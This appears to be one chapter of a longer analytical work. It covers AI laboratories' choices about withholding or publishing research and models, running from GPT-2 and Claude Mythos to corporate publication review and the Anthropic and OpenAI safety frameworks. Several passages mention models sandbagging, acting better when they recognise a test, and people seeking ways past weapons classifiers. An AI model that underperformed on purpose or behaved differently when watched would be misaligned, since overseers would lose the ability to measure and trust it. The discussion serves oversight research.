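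The main objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that past experience does not clearly support their principle. Dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, such as an Australian landowner's release of a few rabbits in 1859. They add that scholars were once far too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone could have done good then and do harm now. That is possible, but it means the formula alone can't show whether a field publishes too much.

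### GPT-2 in stages

The staged release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was the first well-known test of these arguments in AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released a version with 124 million parameters (another word for weights) that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

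OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and said in November that it had found no strong evidence of any. But it also reported that readers found the model's text convincing, and that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

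Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team later published a language model in full, he said that such models did carry dangers, which was a reason for openness because researchers needed access to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of GPT-2 in August to show that an attacker could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that some researchers considered OpenAI's decision a wise precaution while others dismissed it.

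The Brown students showed that OpenAI couldn't keep such a model from people with their skills for long, though they had OpenAI's paper to work from and finished six months after the announcement. Their release gave everyone a comparable model more than two months before OpenAI published its own, yet OpenAI saw no widespread misuse. This suggests that the model was less useful to attackers than OpenAI had feared, though some misuse may have gone unnoticed because good fake comments look like real ones.

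Whatever mistakes OpenAI made about the danger of GPT-2, it eventually released the model's full weights. But this cost it little money, because GPT-2 had little commercial value.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private instead of releasing them in stages, as it had with GPT-2. It sold structured access through an API, which let it watch for abuse and cut off customers. This arrangement also worked well commercially. Björkegren notes that some observers pointed out that the secrecy began when the models became economically useful.

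OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contained no details of the model's size or design, the hardware, the training compute, the data or the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons but did not specify which reason applied to which omission. It said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these reasons against the scientific value of transparency.

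Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in an interview with The Verge that month. He said that competition was the more important reason for the time being and that safety would become more important as models grew more powerful. He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

The GPT-4 report does badly on the four claims. It omits details such as the model's parameter count, which would give a fraudster or a would-be poisoner almost no help. An attacker would be more interested in the report's long account of harmful things the model could do before OpenAI added safeguards. The omitted details were mainly useful to somebody with a data centre who wanted to build another GPT-4, so any safety reason for hiding them had to be about rivals.

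### Mythos Preview and its selected users

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available fits the argument much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. The company made the decision largely because of these skills.

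Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model also combined several Linux flaws in a way that would give an attacker complete control of a machine. Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities.

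Anthropic offered access, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and said it aimed to give defenders a head start.

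The model would clearly help attackers, but defenders could use it too. Letting defenders go first made sense because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired. Graham expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months, so the secrecy was explicitly temporary. Anthropic could enforce it because the partners used the model through an API or a cloud service and never held the weights.

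Graham's forecast looks reasonable so far. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61 per cent on a cybersecurity test on which the later Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent. The two companies used different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable. A rival laboratory having such a model is also different from a criminal gang having one.

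Anthropic kept very little secret about what the model could do. It published a system card of more than 240 pages and a technical account of the model's hacking, and it briefed US government agencies. It withheld only the model itself. In Bostrom's terms, the company accepted an idea hazard and an attention hazard to warn defenders. Graham argued that the security industry needed to know that such capabilities might arrive soon.

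According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, so the company could have reversed it without breaking its own rules. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The initial price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which laboratories charge) suggests that the model was expensive to run, and a company with limited compute might have restricted it even without safety concerns. Giving about 50 organisations a head start also does little for a small hospital that runs its own software, although the hospital benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs something it uses.

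Other restricted models followed. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (Ostrovsky, 2026) described two that OpenAI announced the same month: GPT-5.4-Cyber, for security work, and GPT-Rosalind, for the life sciences. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to "qualified customers" through a trusted access programme.

Anthropic then turned the restriction into a lasting division between two products. Its next model came in two forms, which the system card describes. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, and the starting price had fallen to $8 and $40. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look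 for misuse. Customers can now buy the dangerous capability after passing a check, so preventing misuse depends heavily on how good that check is.

The US government has also overruled the laboratories' choices about access. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It lifted the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

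### Silence as a way to slow down rivals

A newer safety argument for withholding research is that publishing training methods helps rival laboratories catch up, and closer competition gives every laboratory less time to be careful. This argument does not depend on anyone misusing the research, and it could apply to the omissions in the GPT-4 report.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that openness can make it harder for a leading laboratory to put safety first. A laboratory might finish a very powerful model and need six more months to make it safe. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can wait without losing its lead. If the rival has read all its papers and is two months behind, waiting means giving up the lead, possibly to somebody less careful. A safety measure that makes the model slower or less capable poses the same problem. Openness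 also brings more competitors close to the front, which makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

From the beginning, OpenAI's leaders had considered eventually sharing less of their research. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024 during its dispute with Elon Musk, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment. A decade later, Anthropic said that redactions in an assessment by the independent evaluator METR were meant to avoid accelerating other developers.

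Bostrom also saw considerable advantages in openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, which was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. It also lets outsiders help with safety, where they may be especially useful because a laboratory can fool itself more easily about whether a model is safe than about whether it works. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety techniques, risks, goals and plans, and worried mainly about sharing code and algorithms. These categories overlap in practice, since reinforcement learning from human feedback is both a safety technique and an algorithm.

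Secrecy may not slow AI down. Bostrom discusses an old economic argument that companies invest more in research when they can keep the profits from it. If trade secrets make AI research more profitable, they may attract enough investment to make up for the time rivals lose by repeating one another's work. Bostrom thought a single laboratory's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress, but he could not say whether a general rule of openness would.

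The argument also has no obvious limit. Only a few findings would help someone make a virus, but every good training method would help a competitor, and the most profitable methods would help the most. A laboratory that applied the argument consistently would keep the same secrets as a purely commercial company. It would also have to believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and each of them can believe the same about itself.

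A laboratory's lead over its competitors only makes the world safer if the laboratory is willing to slow down and use the time for safety. A laboratory that hides its methods, stays six months ahead and uses that time to release its next model sooner gains the commercial benefit of secrecy without providing the safety benefit.

### Telling the two motives apart

Bostrom warned in 2011 that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. A company's motives are easiest to judge when safety and profit would lead it to do different things.

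Some findings are commercially valuable but harmless, such as a cheaper way to run a chatbot already on sale, while others are hazardous but have little commercial value, such as a prompt that makes every company's models help with a weapon. A company that mostly cares about safety should be relaxed about publishing the first kind, at least when it does little to speed up the race, and strict about the second. A company that mostly cares about its commercial advantage should do the reverse. An outsider could check which pattern a company follows by reading a sample of its publication decisions, including refusals, but the reviewers would need to have recorded their reasons at the time.

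The timing of disclosure also matters. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after it looked for misuse and found little. Likewise, once anyone could download a better model than GPT-4, disclosing GPT-4's size and training compute should no longer have risked accelerating AI development. A company that still keeps such details secret after that point needs another reason.

A third kind of evidence is what the company gives up. Anthropic turned away customers for Mythos Preview and gave access to Google, one of its main competitors. Both decisions suggest a safety motive, but they are weaker evidence than they might be because the announcement brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity and because Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. OpenAI probably didn't restrict GPT-5.6 for commercial advantage, since Altman's complaint suggests that the company would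 have preferred a wider release, but the caution came from the government rather than from OpenAI.

The most convincing evidence for the acceleration argument would be a laboratory delaying a release. The laboratory could commit in advance to spending part of any lead on safety work, tell an outside body how large it believes the lead to be, and then hold back a finished model until that work was done. A company that only wanted to protect its profits would be unlikely to do this, because it would lose sales every week it waited.

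## Peer review and unwelcome findings

A laboratory's paper may go through both peer review and publication review. In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to other specialists, usually anonymous, who judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the work adds anything new. In publication review, the company's own managers, lawyers and press officers decide whether they want the paper to be public, and they can block a sound paper or approve a weak one.

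Publication review usually comes before peer review, so peer reviewers never see the studies it blocks. Suppose Heron's maker runs ten studies of offices that adopt the model. Five find that staff save time, and the other five find that staff lose their jobs. If the company clears only the first five, peer reviewers could check each one carefully and be right to approve it, but readers would still be misled about how Heron affects offices.

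### What peer reviewers can check

Peer reviewers read the argument, look for missing comparisons and point out earlier work that the authors overlooked. They rarely rerun experiments, and they couldn't retrain a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They mostly trust that the authors did what the paper describes.

Other researchers can check more of a paper's work if its code and data are shared. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. The team estimated that independent researchers could reproduce 64 per cent of the 2024 papers, up from 28 per cent in 2014.

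That estimate is an extrapolation. In an earlier study, researchers reproduced 86 per cent of papers that shared code and data, and 33 per cent of those that shared only data. In 2024, 64 per cent of papers shared both and 27 per cent shared only data, and 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 is about 0.64. Nobody reran the 2024 papers, and the 86 per cent figure comes from six successes in seven attempts. The evidence that sharing has increased is much stronger.

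### Documents that only the publisher reviews

Conference papers became easier to check in the same decade that frontier laboratories began announcing much of their work in system cards, technical reports and blog posts, which usually go online without peer review. The company chooses the tests, writes up the results and decides when the document is finished. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was long, but no editor could have required the company to add to it. However, outside bodies now review some companies' risk reports.

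For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and reviewed 180 of its papers and reports. Only 3.8 per cent of the articles contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 17.2 per cent of the papers and reports. "Safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in the articles from 2024 alone. These counts suggest that OpenAI's public articles and research papers emphasise different concerns, but they can't show that OpenAI hid anything.

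In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) scored eight influential papers and reports on how well outsiders could check them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report scored zero out of two on each of transparency, full reporting and independent verification. More formal papers may not do much better. In a separate pilot, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack on its central claim. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and Navaie was the only person who assessed them.

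### Google and the "stochastic parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper on large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several colleagues. Google already used a large language model in its search engine. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned that ever larger models harmed the environment and drew effort away from other research, that nobody could properly document so much training text, and that readers would mistake fluent output for the words of someone accountable. The paper surveyed existing work and contained no new experiments.

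*On the dangers of stochastic parrots* cleared Google's internal approval before its authors submitted it to a conference, according to Bender (2022), a talk of the same name. In late November Google told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked what was wrong with it and who had objected. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her complaint that a manager would only read out feedback from a "privileged and confidential document". Gebru left on 2 December. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation after she threatened to leave unless it met certain conditions.

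Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Google's internal review aimed "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigour, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

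Both reasons had problems. In a letter reported by Vice, Google staff cited internal data showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 per cent came after it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft, which MIT Technology Review obtained, had 128 references and did mention some work on reducing models' costs and measuring their bias.

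The comparison with a journal is also weak. Peer reviewers are often anonymous too, but authors can normally read and answer the reviews, and can submit a rejected paper to another journal. Google's reviewers worked for a company whose products depended on the technology the paper criticised.

The conference's anonymous reviewers had completed their main reviews before the dispute became public, and the conference accepted the paper on 22 December, within about a month of it failing Google's publication review. Google's criticisms could still have had some merit. In *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"*, Goldberg (2021) found the final version much better than an earlier draft and endorsed most of it, but objected to other parts. Other researchers could weigh those objections because both the paper and the critique were public.

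### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google was asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up certain subjects. Employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy had begun in June. It covered dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion and bias in Google's own services. The reporters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this procedure.

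In at least three cases, Google's reviewers asked authors not to show the company's technology in a bad light. A manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding from the real challenges. Their draft had included concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and they removed all references to Google products. In a second paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

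The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that one of the paper's authors, Nicholas Carlini, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about the lawyers' edits. The lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and the authors had to delete their finding about copyrighted content.

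Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone and said they had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. That would explain why they removed "breach", which has a legal meaning, but hardly why they changed "concerns". Dean told staff in early 2021 that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised a questionnaire to help researchers through the process and said most papers would need no extra vetting.

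Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 1,000 projects in a year, so three papers are a tiny share, although reporters could count only the cases they heard about. Google also published all three. But peer reviewers would struggle to detect this kind of editing because they see only the softened version.

### DeepMind's comparisons and OpenAI's economists

Google DeepMind reportedly blocked papers, including some that compared Gemini unfavourably with rival models, so outsiders have no published versions to examine. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, but that could be true even if it had blocked every unflattering comparison.

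At OpenAI, the dispute was over research on jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relays this from WIRED, whose anonymous sources said OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish bad economic news. At least one other team member had left. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for political damage control.

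OpenAI denied suppressing research and said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in an internal message that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. Kwon seems to be defending publication review more than denying that it affected the team's work.

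Having too many reviewers could restrict publication much as a deliberate policy would. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had helped write its publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable. In October 2024, he explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people now reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he could not publish on everything he considered important.

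OpenAI has since published research on job losses. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18 per cent of US jobs were at relatively high risk of elimination in the near term, Morningstar reported. However, they expected reorganisation or growth to be more common than losses even in those jobs, so the finding was fairly easy for OpenAI to release. A study whose main result was bad for the company would be better evidence against the charge.

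In June OpenAI (2026) also invited outside economists to propose projects using its tools and data. It said in the announcement that the projects would have "review processes", but did not say whether it could stop a paper.

### Checking claims about a secret model

Outsiders can sometimes check a result completely without access to the model that produced it. The clearest examples are mathematical proofs, such as those that unreleased models produced in autumn 2026. A proof sets out every step from the assumptions to the conclusion, so a mathematician can check it without knowing anything about the model.

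Software can also do some of the checking. If somebody writes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step follows from the ones before, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. But even a correct proof doesn't show how often the model failed on other problems or how its developers trained it.

A claim that a model is safe is much harder to check, because it is true only if nobody can make the model do something dangerous. Even if a thousand prompts fail to produce dangerous instructions, the next one might succeed. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. An outsider would need access to the model and a full account of the testers' methods, and even then could gather only stronger evidence, not proof.

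A claim that a model is dangerous can be easier to confirm than a claim that it is safe. When Mythos Preview found an old flaw in OpenBSD, programmers could examine the flaw without running Mythos. Outsiders can therefore often verify a laboratory's most impressive claims about what a secret model can do, but they have to take its most reassuring claims about safety largely on trust.

### The disclosure ladder

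In July 2026, Navaie proposed a code of eight principles for safety research that would have laboratories disclose their evidence even when they keep the model secret. Navaie compares laboratories to drug companies, which do not publish how they manufacture a drug but publish their trial plans, the side effects and the statistical methods they chose in advance. An AI laboratory could likewise keep its weights private and still publish what it tested, what would have counted as failure and what went wrong.

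The code's disclosure ladder has four levels, which the table applies to a test of whether Heron helps people design viruses:

| Level | What the laboratory releases | Heron's virus test |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, test procedure and overall results, plus data where the law allows | Everything needed to repeat the test |
| L1: public with redactions | The same without hazardous details, and with the reason on record | Scores and method, but not the prompts |
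| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The prompts, for an approved university team |
| L3: delayed release | A notice now and the material later | A notice now, and the prompts once safeguards exist |

To withhold anything, the laboratory would convene a committee that included at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The committee would record who might misuse the material, how much harm was likely, whether redaction would be enough, which level applied and when to reconsider. The laboratory would publish the members' names and a short notice of the decision, and anyone could challenge the decision. Researchers would also have to register their plans in advance and report failed or negative results.

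The analogy with drugs leaves out regulation. A drug company registers its trials because laws and medical journals require it, and it can't sell the drug without approval. A laboratory that adopted Navaie's code alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoided. Navaie acknowledges this and suggests that conferences, research funders and regulators make the rules compulsory. The code is also untested in practice, and nobody has shown that following it makes research more reliable. A second person checked the scores for only three of the eight papers.

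### Applying the ladder to Gebru's paper

Google would have found it hard to justify withholding the "stochastic parrots" paper under these rules, because the committee would have had to name somebody who could misuse a survey of published research. A thin literature review is not a ground for secrecy at any level of the ladder, so Google would have had to make that criticism in public. Gebru would also have learned who made the decision, which was one of her requests.

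The paper came out anyway, because Bender had tenure at a university. The code might have changed the list of authors, because Google still did not allow its employees to appear under their own affiliation. It requires authors to disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and readers can't judge a conflict if they don't know who wrote the paper. The code might also have prevented the confrontation that ended with Gebru's departure, but only if Google had agreed to follow it or a conference had made it a condition of acceptance.

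The ladder would help OpenAI's economists less, because they had no outside co-author who could publish without the company's consent. Registering studies in advance might help them more. If the team had publicly registered a study of job losses before knowing the results, OpenAI could still have declined to publish it, but outsiders would have known to ask what the study found.

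## How laboratories assess hazards internally

Safety frameworks began as a way for a company to commit to a response before it knew what its next model could do, somewhat like registering a study in advance. The evaluator METR developed the idea, and Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. The company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, but said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Heron, the imaginary model, would go through roughly the same steps at either company.

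### Listing the threats

OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Three kinds of ability qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

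The newer OpenAI document sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so an attack that killed 200 people would count under it but not under the other document. It also adds manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model.

Anthropic lists four threats. A model could help people with basic technical training build known chemical or biological weapons, or help a well-funded team develop new ones. It could also sabotage an organisation that relies on it, or automate research, especially AI research. The AI commentator thezvi found it odd, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that hacking was not among the core threats. The omission is consistent with the fact that the framework did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

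### Testing for the ability

Heron's testers try to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. They give it tools and repeated attempts, and they may switch off the filters that normally block dangerous answers. This is called elicitation, and if the testers do it badly, Heron will look safer than it is.

In a 2024 review that is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities.

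OpenAI treats the results of a single round of elicitation as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better methods. It runs automated tests on each model first, and can then gather evidence that takes more time and money, such as the results of attacks by human experts. A model may also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't prevent this, it plans to use a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

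### Comparing the result with a threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of ability, High and Critical. Heron would reach High in biology if it gave a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It would reach Critical if it let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and without human help.

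No test score corresponds exactly to "meaningful". OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Two careful people could disagree about Heron's results. OpenAI says that in some doubtful cases it has treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast. Suppose that laboratories would normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods each year. The combined gain would be 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain.

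A doubling crosses Anthropic's threshold only if it is plausible that automation caused much of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic and METR later differed over how much research had already accelerated. OpenAI's comparable Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or, for several months running, developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The same doubling could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

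### Choosing safeguards and writing the case

If Heron reaches High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release and strong protection for the weights. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. It also pays outsiders who find ways around these classifiers. For more capable future models, Anthropic no longer specifies a list of controls, which it came to regard as too rigid. Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that a small team could not use the model or its stolen weights to cause a catastrophe.

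The staff then write down their reasoning. OpenAI produces one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that conclusion outdated. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a single risk report covering its models, and it adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

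Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such a case works. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models probably can't do much harmful planning or action without leaving traces. Others are that the known problems do little harm, that severe hidden ones are unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch most of the harmful behaviour in time. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

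thezvi agreed with some of the claims but not with the structure. Several later claims fail if the first one is wrong, as Anthropic concedes, and much of the evidence for the first comes from tests that a model might recognise as tests. Anthropic also analysed eight specific routes to disaster, and ruling out eight routes says little about a ninth that nobody thought of. Unlike the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider, a laboratory has no natural record of similar events to fall back on. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, which is a curious choice of referee for a report on whether Claude can be trusted. Even so, Claude raised one of thezvi's concerns, that a company tends to train its models towards whatever it is going to measure.

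### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the complete risk report.

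The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic accepts a high risk largely because other companies' models would pose it anyway. This extra check is sensible because any company can use that argument at any time. The trust can also demand an outside review, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group studies both reports and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Sam Altman had left it.

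The other three companies have disclosed less about who makes the decision. The table lists the powers in each company's framework, with the date of the version. It omits a board's general power to dismiss the chief executive.

| Company and version | Who decides | Who advises or may object | Who outside management can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts, and staff who report breaches | Board and trust, but only if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
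| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | The board's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The "appropriate corporate governance body", such as an internal safety council | Staff who prepare the safety case | Nobody named |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | Research and product teams, and other reviewers | Nobody named |
| xAI, August 2025 | Nobody named | Staff responsible for particular risks | Nobody named |

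A board that can stop a release still depends on what staff tell it. The blogger Goryachev relays a Financial Times report from August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested for biological and hacking dangers. Senior staff in several other teams took over the work. They may do it just as well, but no single team is now responsible for reporting dangers. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. Thezvi thought this "rather bonkers crazy, especially if true".

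### Promises and judgements

A company can promise to stop if a model reaches a certain threshold and to resume only once certain safeguards are in place, or it can promise only to review the evidence at that point and do what seems best. Most frameworks mix the two, and the difference matters most when stopping would be expensive.

The advantage of making a promise early is that the company doesn't yet have a finished model to sell. Outsiders can also check whether the company keeps the promise, at least if it has defined the threshold clearly. The disadvantage is that the company knows less than it will later. Anthropic, for example, originally promised to repeat its full set of tests every three months, but found that this led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and extended the interval to six months.

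A company that judges a hazard later can use everything it has learned, but the people making the judgement have a release date and competitors to think about, and they can also change the rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The board approves each change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some revisions added checks, such as the trust's right to demand an outside review, while others rewrote the thresholds for new biological weapons and for automated research.

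thezvi expects a laboratory whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects it to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line, and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far. His complaint is that a commitment ought to bind a company even when the company thinks the case shouldn't count. The bar for relaxing a rule should be especially high when a pending release depends on it.

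Anthropic now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals but does not promise to meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to have an internal method of finding ways past its weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. This was a fairly clear test, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had passed.

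### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important promise in Anthropic's original policy was to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until February 2026, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

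On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped this unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's main reason is that public safety depends on all developers together. If it stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

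Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay. The first applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

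These conditions leave out the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead, and the second condition would apply only if Anthropic knew a great deal about its competitors' private safety work.

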